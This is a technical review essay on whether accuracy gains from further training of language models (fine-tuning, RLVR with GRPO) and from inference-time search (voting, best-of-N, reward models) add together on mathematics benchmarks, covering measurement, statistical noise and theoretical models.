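# Combining Training and Inference-Time Search in Mathematical Reasoning: Are the Gains Additive?

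## Training, search and what "additive" means

A language model answers a mathematics problem by writing out a solution piece by piece, ending with a final answer. Developers can raise the share of problems it gets right in two broad ways. They can train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output) and makes a correct solution more likely on every attempt. Or they can leave the weights alone and use more computation on each problem, mainly by generating many solutions and picking one. This second approach is called inference-time search, and developers can combine it with further training.

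The benefit of combining training and search is harder to determine. Training may already enable the model to solve the problems that search would have helped with, so search adds less. But training may also give search better solutions to choose from. Researchers have studied this mostly on small models with publicly available weights. Their experiments can't settle the question without a definition of "the gains add", and the usual definition leaves more unspecified than it seems to.

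### Training changes the policy

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used it for a language model that maps a problem and the steps written so far to a next step. Repeating this until the solution is complete gives a probability distribution over final answers. Given the same problem a hundred times, a model might reach the right answer thirty times, the same wrong answer forty times and various other wrong answers the remaining thirty. Training changes this distribution, while search is meant to make better use of samples from it without changing it.

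Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of training. The developer collects worked solutions and adjusts the model's weights to make the text of those solutions more probable. Uesato and colleagues did this with the solutions supplied with a set of school word problems. They stopped after 70 updates, a little over two passes through the data, because the model's fit to held-out solutions had begun to worsen.

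Expert iteration replaces the human solutions with the model's own. It alternates between searching for solutions better than the policy's usual output and fine-tuning the policy on them. In the simplest version that Uesato and colleagues ran, the search sampled 96 solutions per training problem and discarded those with a wrong final answer; in another, it kept the solution that a reward model scored highest. A single round of such filtering and fine-tuning is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This kind of training therefore already includes search. The policy learns to produce in one attempt what previously took up to 96, which is one reason to suspect that a later search will add less.

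Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also relies on an automatic check of the final answer, but it uses wrong solutions too. Each update makes rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). For each problem, GRPO draws a group of solutions (64 in that paper), scores them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the update raises or lowers each solution's probability. If two of eight solutions are right, with a reward of 1 against 0, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every result is zero, so the scores don't raise or lower any solution's probability. Two other terms in the formula limit how far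 the policy can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a learned reward model, which RLVR replaces with the exact check.

An exact check needs a known answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as the main limit of verifiable rewards. It affects search more than training, because the developer has the answer key during training but nobody has it at inference, so search needs another way to choose among candidate solutions.

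### Search chooses among answers

Without search, the standard procedure is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one) at every position and so produces one fixed answer. Search needs varied candidates, so it samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes those probabilities more even, and lowering it favors the most probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, sampling is the same as greedy decoding.

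Whatever then picks one answer from the N drawn is the selector. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer and needs no second model. Best-of-N returns the solution to which a reward model gives the highest score. Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores behind each distinct final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

answer = the *a* that maximises the sum of score(*i*) over all solutions *i* ending in *a*

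The three selection methods can return different answers from the same set of solutions. Suppose that six solutions end in 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20, with scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, the most frequent answer. Best-of-N returns 20, which has the highest individual score. Reward-weighted voting returns 15, because its scores total 1.1, compared with 0.9 for 20 and 0.8 for 12.

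Early results on which of these works best are mixed. Uesato and colleagues found that weighting cut the error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored solution. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) drew 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model. Combining votes with their reward model lowered accuracy on school problems from 93.2% to 92.4% but raised it on competition problems from 44.5% to 45.2%. These differences are small, but "search" in an experiment always means one particular selector, and a result for one selector may not hold for another.

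Step-level search applies the selector earlier. The model proposes several candidates for the next step, a reward model scores them, and the search continues from the best one. Some variants keep a tree of partial solutions and continue from several of the best. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing step by step raised error by one to two points compared with choosing among finished solutions.

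### Reward models and where their labels come from

An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether a complete solution reaches the correct final answer. Its training data are easy to produce by sampling solutions to problems with known answers and labeling each one right or wrong. However, a solution with faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer and be labeled correct.

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. Training one requires step labels, which can come from people or be generated automatically. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then counted every step before it as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. This gave them 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had annotators label steps as positive, negative or neutral. The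 resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Human marking on that scale is expensive, so Math-Shepherd automated it. From a given step, a model completes the solution several times (eight in the paper), and a program checks the final answers. Under the "hard" rule, a step counts as good if at least one completion succeeds. Under the "soft" rule, its label is the fraction that succeed, so a step with three successes in eight gets 1 under the hard rule and 0.375 under the soft one. Both labels measure how promising a step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct, because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right one. The labels therefore depend on the model that wrote the completions, which matters once training has replaced that model with another.

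Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRMs trained on completion-based labels, human labels and labels from a large language model acting as judge. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, the PRM with human labels scored 56.5 on average, the judge-based one 46.5 and the completion-based one 40.1 (out of 100, balancing missed errors against false alarms). When the same PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, though the gaps were narrow, with 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 65.9% for completion-based labels. A PRM can therefore be worse at recognising sound reasoning but no worse at picking right answers, and measurements of search reflect only the second ability.

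Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Three common rules are to multiply the scores, take the lowest, or use the last step's score. The product and the minimum can rank solutions differently, because the product works slightly against longer solutions. Four steps at 0.9 each have a product of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.9, while two steps at 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.72 and a minimum of 0.8. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two rules when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, with accuracy of 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that the right rule depends on the labels. The last step's score worked clearly better with completion-based labels, since it already estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds, but the product and the minimum did better with human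 or judge labels.

### What the experiments measure, and on which problems

Pass@1 is the average share of problems that a single sampled answer solves. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Best-of-N accuracy is the share for which the selector picks a correct answer from those N. No selector can exceed coverage, and only an exact checker reaches it.

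Coverage can be considerably higher than the accuracy achieved by selecting one answer. Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. Coverage was 74.7%. Majority voting reached 66.2%, the best PRM of the same size 67.6%, and a PRM ten times larger 69.3%. Even the strongest selector therefore fell more than five points short of coverage. Coverage somewhat overstates the model's ability, though, because it counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues found more common on harder problems.

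Most of the experiments use four sets of problems:

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- MATH contains competition problems from several branches of school mathematics, with 5,000 in the test set.
- MATH500 is a random 500 of those 5,000, which Lightman and colleagues set aside after moving the other 4,500 into their training data.
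- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder competition with 30 problems a year.

GSM8K has little room left to show gains from combining training and search. The Qwen model had 98.1% coverage with eight answers and 96.7% majority-vote accuracy, so a better selector could add at most 1.4 points.

### The four-cell comparison

To find out whether two gains add, an experimenter needs four accuracies: the untrained policy without search, the trained policy without search, the untrained policy with search, and the trained policy with search. "Untrained" here means before the extra training under study. The quantity of interest is the interaction,

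*I* = A(both) − A(trained) − A(search) + A(neither)

where A is accuracy. This is the standard notion for two treatments given together. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, describes it as asking whether the combined effect differs from the separate effects of each treatment alone. Rearranged, *I* is the gain from search on the trained policy minus the gain from search on the untrained one. A value of zero means that the gains add, a negative value that they overlap, and a positive value that they reinforce each other.

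Testing whether the gains are additive requires results for all four combinations of training and search, but published headline figures often cover only three. On MATH, DeepSeekMath's fine-tuned model scored 46.8%. GRPO raised that to 51.7%, and a majority vote over 64 answers from the GRPO model raised it to 60.9%. These gains of 4.9 and 9.2 points would sum to the total of 14.1 whether or not the effects were additive, because the second gain is measured from where the first ended. We would also need the score for a majority vote over 64 answers from the model before GRPO to tell whether voting adds more or less than 9.2 points without GRPO.

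The cells must also differ only in training and search. It is easy to change the temperature as well, by using a greedy answer in one cell and sampled answers in another. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that temperature alone moved accuracy by up to 15 points across nine models. The selector may also change, which is less obvious. Uesato and colleagues generally trained each ORM on samples from the policy it would later judge. This is sensible practice, but any interaction measured this way mixes the effect of the policy with that of a refitted selector.

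### Additive on which scale?

Suppose a policy solves 60% of problems. Training alone raises this to 70%, search alone to 75%, and the two together to 82%. In percentage points, *I* is 82 − 70 − 75 + 60 = −3, so the gains seem to overlap. But gains can also be measured on other scales, where additive gains would produce a different combined score.

| Scale | How the separate gains combine | Prediction for both | A measured 82% is |
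|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 60 + 10 + 15 | 85% | below additive |
| Error rates | 40% × 0.75 × 0.625 = 18.75% error | 81.25% | above additive |
| Log-odds | odds of 1.5 × 1.56 × 2 = 4.67 | 82.4% | close to additive |

In the second row, training cuts the error rate from 40% to 30%, a factor of 0.75, and search cuts it to 25%, a factor of 0.625. If both factors hold when the methods are combined, 18.75% of problems remain unsolved. The third row uses the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, which rise from 1.5 to 2.33 with training and to 3 with search. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which gives the row its name.

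Percentage points suit practical decisions because someone deciding whether to use both methods wants to know how many more problems the pair will solve. Epidemiologists have long faced the same choice of scale with disease risks. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, reports general agreement that the additive scale is the right one for public health, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* cites several authors who prefer it for similar reasons. However, the additive scale can predict impossible results when accuracy is high. If training alone raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and search alone raised it from 60% to 85%, additivity would predict 105% for the pair. A negative interaction is then certain before anyone runs the experiment, so finding one reveals nothing about how the methods work.

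Error rates suit a question about mechanism because each method can be treated as removing a fixed fraction of failures. The product then gives the combined error rate if search rescues the same fraction of failures after training as before. *Annual Research Review* likewise recommends a multiplicative model where causes act in successive stages. If accuracy is higher than predicted, search removes a larger share of the trained policy's failures than of the untrained policy's.

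Adding gains in log-odds never gives an accuracy above 100% or below zero. Log-odds also treat solved and unsolved problems symmetrically, which helps when comparing an easy benchmark with a hard one. Logistic regression uses this scale, so an analyst who fits one to right and wrong answers and reads off the interaction term has chosen log-odds, perhaps unintentionally. The drawback is that a unit of log-odds has no direct practical meaning. The same increase in log-odds that takes one model from 50% to 60% takes another from 90% to only 93.1%.

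No experiment can decide which scale is correct. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. Saying only that training and search "are not additive" is therefore almost uninformative. Results that agree across scales support stronger claims. In the example, a combined accuracy above 85% would mean reinforcement on all three scales, and one below 81.25% would mean overlap on all three. A reversal would support an even stronger claim. If training helps single answers but the trained policy with search does worse than the untrained policy with search, say 74% against 75%, the interaction is negative on every scale that preserves the order of accuracies.

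### How much noise an interaction carries

The three predictions in the example lie within four points of each other, and many experiments cannot measure an interaction that precisely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population, so an accuracy *p* on *n* problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 40% accuracy on 500 problems, this is 2.2 percentage points. An interaction combines four such accuracies. If their errors are independent, the variances add, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large, about 4.4 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends almost nine points to either side. The accuracies in the example are higher, which would lower the standard error on 500 problems to 4.0 points, but the interaction of −3 would still be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard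 error to one point would take nearly 8,000 problems, more than the MATH test set contains.

Pairing results by problem reduces the standard error. All four cells normally use the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one policy tends to be hard for the other, so computing the interaction for each problem and then averaging removes much of this shared variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired difference between two models has about the same standard error as a single model's accuracy. On 500 problems at 40% accuracy, that is 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 without pairing. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so if the rule holds for both and their errors are unrelated, its standard error falls from 4.4 to roughly 3.1 points.

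Answering each problem several times also reduces noise. Wang separates the noise from sampling different answers to the same problem from the noise from the choice of problems. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the first kind, but in comparisons between models on MATH500, that kind was typically more than twice as large as the second. In Miller's example, where the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answering every problem four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Repeats take a lot of compute in the cells with search, since one repeat of best-of-64 requires 64 new solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues instead drew one large pool of solutions per problem and took many subsamples from it.

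The noise is far worse on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves accuracy by 3.3 points. At 40% accuracy, the standard error is 8.9 points for one cell with a single run and about 18 points for an unpaired interaction. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found spreads of 5 to 15 points from the seed alone. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two separate sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

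Coverage is noisier than pass@1 on such a small set. In 16 repeats on AIME 2024 with eight answers per problem, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a pass@1 of 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and a coverage of 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Coverage varies more because it reduces the eight answers to each problem to a single yes or no, while pass@1 averages them. The accuracy of a vote or a best-of-N choice also depends on one outcome per problem, so the cells with search will usually be the least certain of the four.

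All of these figures are calculated for a fixed trained policy. Wang notes that the random seed and the number of training steps add further variation, which an experiment with one training run cannot measure, however many problems and repeats it uses.

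## What mathematical models predict

Simple models of sampling and selection predict the sign of the interaction between training and search, and sometimes its size. Their predictions differ mainly because of their assumptions about how training changes the spread of a policy's answers and how reliably the selector recognises a correct one. The easiest case to solve is a selector that never errs, because its accuracy equals coverage.

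### Search with an exact checker

Suppose that a policy solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt and that search draws N independent answers. All N are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

The derivative of coverage with respect to *p* is N(1 − *p*)^(N−1), so a small increase in *p* from training raises coverage by about that increase times this factor. When *p* is close to zero, the factor is close to N, because every attempt benefits and two attempts rarely succeed on the same problem. At *p* = 0.5 with 16 attempts, the factor is only 0.0005, because the untrained policy would almost certainly have found a right answer. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a factor of the same form for best-of-N with a graded reward, where the share of lower-scoring answers replaces 1 − *p*.

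The factor equals 1 when (1 − *p*)^(N−1) = 1/N, which gives a threshold of

*p* = 1 − N^(−1/(N−1))

The threshold success rate is about 0.26 for 8 answers, 0.17 for 16 and 0.06 for 64. Search amplifies a small training gain below this threshold and reduces it above. Heavier search therefore amplifies training gains only on harder problems.

For larger training gains, the interaction on one problem is the change in the search gain (coverage minus *p*). With 16 answers, the search gain peaks at 78 points when *p* is at the threshold and falls on either side. Training that takes a problem from 5% to 50% moves it past the peak but barely changes the search gain, from 51 points to 50. Training that takes the same problem to 90% cuts the search gain to 10 points, because only 10 points remain.

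A benchmark averages over many problems, and the average of *p* does not determine the average coverage. Take a set of hard problems that the untrained policy solves 5% of the time each, and two ways of doubling pass@1:

| Policy | pass@1 | Coverage with 16 answers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, every problem at 5% | 5% | 56% | |
| Trained, every problem at 10% | 10% | 81% | +20 points |
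| Trained, half at 20% and half at 0% | 10% | 49% | −12 points |

The two trained policies have the same single-answer accuracy. With search, one scores 25 points higher than the untrained policy and the other scores 7 points lower, because no number of attempts can solve a problem whose *p* is zero. For the second policy, training raises accuracy without search but lowers it with search, so the interaction between training and search is negative on every scale.

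In other cases, the choice of scale matters a great deal. On a single problem, let *q* = 1 − *p* be the chance of failure. Search lowers it from *q* to *q*^N, so the fraction of failures that remain after search is *q*^(N−1), which is smaller for a better policy. Search also multiplies the odds of success by 1 + 1/*q* + 1/*q*² + … + 1/*q*^(N−1), which grows as *q* falls. Training therefore always reinforces search on a single problem when gains are measured on the error-rate or log-odds scale, even above the threshold, where the gains overlap when measured in percentage points.

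Majority voting has no checker, so it follows a different curve. If a problem has only two plausible answers, a vote over 15 attempts is right 35% of the time at *p* = 0.45 and 65% of the time at *p* = 0.55, so a 10-point gain from training becomes a 31-point gain after the vote. Raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 improves the vote by less than 5 points. Voting amplifies training gains most on problems where the right answer is about to overtake the most common wrong one, not on the hardest problems.

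### Training as a tilt of the policy

These calculations take the change in *p* as given. Predicting it requires a model of training, and most theory uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The new policy π maximises

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Define the tilted policy π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*, where *r*(*y*) is the reward of answer *y* and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for *r* and substituting it into the objective gives β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by exp(*r*/β) and rescales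 the results. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and describes its later rediscovery in work on language models.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that under RLVR's reward of 1 or 0, the tilt multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β). The odds of success therefore rise by the same factor, and the log-odds rise by 1/β. Raising the success rate to 90% requires a 1/β of about 4.4 when starting from 10%, and about 2.2 when starting from 50%. The relative probabilities among correct answers stay the same, as do those among wrong answers.

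This last property lets the gains add when the checker is imperfect. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and search returns the first answer it accepts. The odds that the returned answer is right are then *pt*/((1 − *p*)*f*), which is the original odds times *t*/*f*. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this assuming the checker's errors are independent of the policy's once correctness is known. The ideal tilt does not change the mix of wrong answers, so *t* and *f* stay the same after training, and the gains from training and search add exactly in log-odds.

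For example, let *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and suppose training raises *p* from 20% to 40%. Search alone reaches 69%, and the combination reaches 86%. The gains add exactly in log-odds, but in percentage points the combined gain is 3.5 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Additivity in log-odds holds for each problem separately, but not after averaging over problems of different difficulty. It also fails if training shifts the wrong answers toward ones the checker tends to accept, because *f* then rises.

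Practical algorithms depart from the uniform tilt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes idealised GRPO updates as tilts of the starting policy whose strength depends on the current success rate, *p*. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when rewards are right-or-wrong. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, the log-odds of success therefore shift by 1/(β√(*p*(1 − *p*))), which is 4.6/β at a success rate of 5% and 2/β at 50%. The shift is larger on difficult problems, where search amplifies gains. A problem that the starting policy never solves stays unsolved, because the tilt multiplies a success probability of zero.

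An ideal tilt raises the odds on every problem that the policy can solve at all, so it cannot produce the third row of the table. Dymetman attributes the loss of diversity to limits on what the model can represent. In his toy experiment, a policy writes sequences of three tokens from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent that rule. As the penalty weakens, the share of valid sequences approaches 100%. But when the penalty has weakened to 1/β = 10, the policy puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences, because such a model can memorise one valid sequence more easily than it can spread probability over all nine.

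Dymetman offers this as a qualitative explanation of why coverage falls after RLVR. The explanation also has to assume that the concentration carries over to problems where the favored answer or method is wrong, because a policy that always gives the same right answer to a problem still has full coverage on that problem.

### When the reward is a score

Reward models give scores, and search with a score has its own arithmetic. Suppose that the scores of a policy's answers to one problem follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the density at score *r* by exp(*r*/β), so the new density is proportional to

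exp(−(*r* − μ)²/2σ² + *r*/β)

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(*r* − μ − σ²/β)²/2σ² plus a constant. The distribution after training is therefore also Gaussian, with its mean shifted from μ to μ + σ²/β and σ unchanged. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives the general rule, which applies whenever the reward is linear in the statistic that defines the family of distributions.

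Best-of-N returns an average score of μ + *c*σ, where *c* is the expected maximum of N draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The four cells of the comparison are therefore

- neither: μ
- training only: μ + σ²/β
- search only: μ + *c*σ
- both: μ + σ²/β + *c*σ

and the interaction is exactly zero. The derivation requires Gaussian scores, training that reaches the exact optimum, and the same reward in training and search. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, show that the search term needs less, since a Gaussian upper tail is enough to predict the best-of-N score closely when N is large.

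If training narrows the spread to a smaller σ′, search adds *c*σ′ and the interaction is *c*(σ′ − σ). A 20% narrowing reduces the gain from search by 0.35σ with 16 answers and 0.47σ with 64, so the overlap grows with the amount of search. Even an exact tilt can narrow the spread of outputs if the reward has a peak. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) solves the case of Gaussian outputs *x* with reward −(*x* − *a*)², which peaks at *x* = *a*. A tilt of strength λ divides the variance by 1 + 2λσ² because it pulls outputs towards *a* from both sides.

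Distilling search into the policy shows the overlap most clearly. Let *F*(*r*) be the chance that one answer scores at most *r*. The best of M independent answers scores at most *r* only if all M do, which has probability *F*(*r*)^M. Suppose a policy is trained to reproduce this distribution perfectly with a single answer. The best of N answers from that policy then scores at most *r* with probability (*F*(*r*)^M)^N = *F*(*r*)^(MN). Best-of-4 on top of a distilled best-of-4 therefore equals best-of-16 from the original policy. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is 1.77σ, less than the 2.06σ obtained by adding the two separate gains of 1.03σ.

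Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, used this property to train in stages, repeatedly distilling a small best-of-N instead of distilling a large one once. They also showed that best-of-N is itself the optimum of KL-regularised training. For continuous scores, best-of-N multiplies the original density by N·*F*^(N−1), which is a tilt with reward log *F* and β = 1/(N − 1). The additive and overlapping cases are therefore both tilts, but with different rewards. A raw Gaussian score has no upper limit, while log *F* flattens towards zero among the best answers. A tilt by log *F* therefore removes poor answers but hardly separates good ones from very good ones, so the distribution narrows, to a standard deviation of 0.70σ after best-of-4.

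Best-of-N also gains nearly as much as possible for its divergence from the original policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a known bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the KL divergence between the two, which is 1.84 for 16 answers. A Gaussian tilt with that divergence would gain 1.92σ, compared with 1.77σ for best-of-16.

Soft best-of-N closes the gap by picking among the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*r*/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for bounded rewards, the expected reward of soft best-of-N approaches that of the tilted policy with a relative error of order 1/N. With enough samples, training at strength 1/β followed by soft search at strength 1/λ therefore amounts to a single tilt of strength 1/β + 1/λ. Whether the gains also add depends on how reward responds to strength. Reward rises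 linearly with strength for Gaussian scores and levels off for bounded ones.

### Why additive reward need not mean additive accuracy

Because each answer is either right or wrong, a steady rise in score can produce very uneven rises in accuracy. Suppose that the score ranks answers perfectly, that an answer is correct when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, and that training raises the mean score by 0.36σ without changing σ, so that the gains add exactly in score. If the untrained policy exceeds the threshold 5% of the time, training doubles this to 10%, and the interaction with 16 answers is +20 points, as in the table. If the untrained policy exceeds it half the time, the same shift raises single-answer accuracy to 64%, but search alone already solves nearly every problem, so the interaction is −14 points.

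The contrast is even sharper with distillation. With an exact checker, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time reaches 18.5% after distilling best-of-4, 18.5% with best-of-4 search, and 56% with both. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 24 points. If the model starts at 50%, the combined gain is 37 points less than the sum. The gains from the same procedure also overlap when the outcome is a Gaussian score.

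A learned reward is also only a proxy for true quality, but gains from training and search can still add. If the proxy and true quality are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, each standard deviation of proxy score gained through either method raises quality by ρ standard deviations, so the quality gains add. However, a proxy learned from limited data cannot keep a constant correlation with true quality far into the upper tail.

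Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turned this limit into a bound. They treat the possible responses as having independent Gaussian true rewards, which the developer can learn about only from M pairwise comparisons. If *K* is the divergence from the starting policy and *a* the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

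σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*a*M)})

The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, including training and search together. With *a*M = 1,000, it caps the gain in true reward at 3.9σ. Training that gains 2.5σ is within this cap, as is best-of-100, which gains about the same. Their gains would add up to 5σ in proxy reward, but at least 1.1σ of that would not appear in the true reward.

When gains add, divergence from the original policy also grows faster than the total gain. A Gaussian shift of 1σ has a divergence of 0.5 from its starting point, but two such shifts in a row have a divergence of 2. Aouad and colleagues tested their law on proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of true preferences. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variance for both best-of-N and tilting. They used a mixture of chat, code and mathematics prompts and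 measured reward, so the fit supports the cap on reward but does not show how much the cap lowers accuracy on a mathematics benchmark.

### Models in which training changes the search curve

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts *k*. Real benchmarks mix problems of very different difficulty, so the problems still unsolved after *k* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*. If the share of problems with a success rate below *p* shrinks like *p*^*b*, the failure rate falls like *k*^(−*b*), a power law.

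Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derived how training changes the exponent *b*. His model is a linear regression in which each problem has its own noise level, and a few problems are extremely noisy. Training fits the regression to one noisy example per problem. At inference, an attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the target falls close enough to the prediction, and a perfect checker accepts any success. (A language model varies its answers while the target stays fixed, but Levi shows that for small tolerances this affects only constants.)

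Failures then come from intrinsic noise and from prediction error that training has not yet removed. The exponent is the smaller of two numbers, one set by the noise and the other inversely proportional to that prediction error. More training data therefore steepens the curve until the exponent reaches the limit set by the noise.

If the power law held from the first attempt, for example, an untrained model with an 80% failure rate and an exponent of 0.5 would fail 20% of the time after 16 attempts. A trained model with a 60% failure rate and an exponent of 1 would fail 3.75% of the time. Independent effects on the error rate would give 15%, so by that measure training and search would strongly reinforce each other. In accuracy, however, their combined gain would be about 4 percentage points less than the sum of their separate gains. Once the exponent reaches its limit, more training only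 multiplies the failure rate by a constant. Search still multiplies it by *k*^(−*b*), so further training and search combine exactly as independent effects on the error rate would.

Levi concludes from this that a budget should go to training while the exponent is still rising, and to attempts afterwards. He checked the pattern on GSM8K by fine-tuning a small language model on a larger one's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 problems. The exponent rose with the number of problems and then levelled off. However, this was supervised learning, which can give a weak model abilities it lacked. In the regression model, more data also reduces average error across problems, so it doesn't cover training that improves performance on some problems but worsens it on others.

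Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached a different result with a related model. A hidden linear rule, the "teacher", generates the data, and Bayesian regression on *n* examples yields a Gaussian distribution of predictions with spread *s* around a mean that misses the teacher's value by Δ. Search draws *k* predictions and selects one by a reward that measures closeness to a second linear rule. If that rule equals the teacher and search takes the best-scoring draw, the expected squared error for large *k* is

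(π*s*²/*k*²) · exp(Δ²/*s*²)

where π is the usual constant. The reason is geometric. If the density of predictions at the target is *g*, the nearest of *k* draws lies at a distance of order 1/(*gk*), and squaring this gives the 1/*k*². Training changes *s* and Δ and so the constant in front, but never the exponent. The exponent stays fixed here because predictions for every problem follow a Gaussian with appreciable density at the target, whereas Levi's model includes problems on which success is arbitrarily rare.

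In this model, doubling the number of samples *k* cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the training data barely helps once data are plentiful and the prior is broad. The advantage of search shrinks as the task gets noisier, and Halder and Pehlevan also found settings with weaker selection where adding data helps more than adding samples. If the reward differs substantially from the teacher, error falls up to some finite *k* and then rises again. They saw the same pattern on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a weak judge, and an almost steady power-law decline in error with a strong process reward model (PRM). They present these results only as qualitative support for the theory.

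One of their results is that, when selection is soft, the best reward differs slightly from the teacher, by an amount proportional to the policy's systematic error. A selector that compensates for the untrained policy's systematic error is therefore no longer the best one after training has reduced that error. In the four-cell comparison, using the same selector in both cells with search can therefore favor the policy it suits better.

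### Is best-of-N optimal with an imperfect reward?

If best-of-N were a poor way to use a reward model, a negative interaction could reflect a wasteful search method instead of a limit on search itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured the shortfall in true reward relative to some better policy. It depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on answers from the sampled policy, and on a density ratio *D*, the average factor by which the better policy favors its own answers over the sampled policy. (They call *D* coverage, but it is a different quantity from pass@N.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short by at most

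*D*/N + ε√N

As N grows, the first term falls because good answers are more likely to turn up in the sample, and the second rises because the sample contains more answers that the reward model badly overrates. With the best N, the shortfall is of order (*D*ε²)^(1/3), while no method can guarantee better than ε√*D*. For *D* = 4 and ε = 0.1, these come to 0.34 and 0.20. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-N does no better than the (*D*ε²)^(1/3) rate. They also designed a more cautious sampling rule that reaches the ε√*D* limit and does not deteriorate as N grows.

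Right-or-wrong rewards are an exception. The ideal policy for them is the original one restricted to correct answers, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, 1/*p*, where *p* is the original policy's probability of answering correctly. The average density ratio therefore equals the largest one, and Huang and colleagues prove that in this case best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The right N is of order (1/*p*)·log(1/ε), and the remaining shortfall is of order ε/√*p*.

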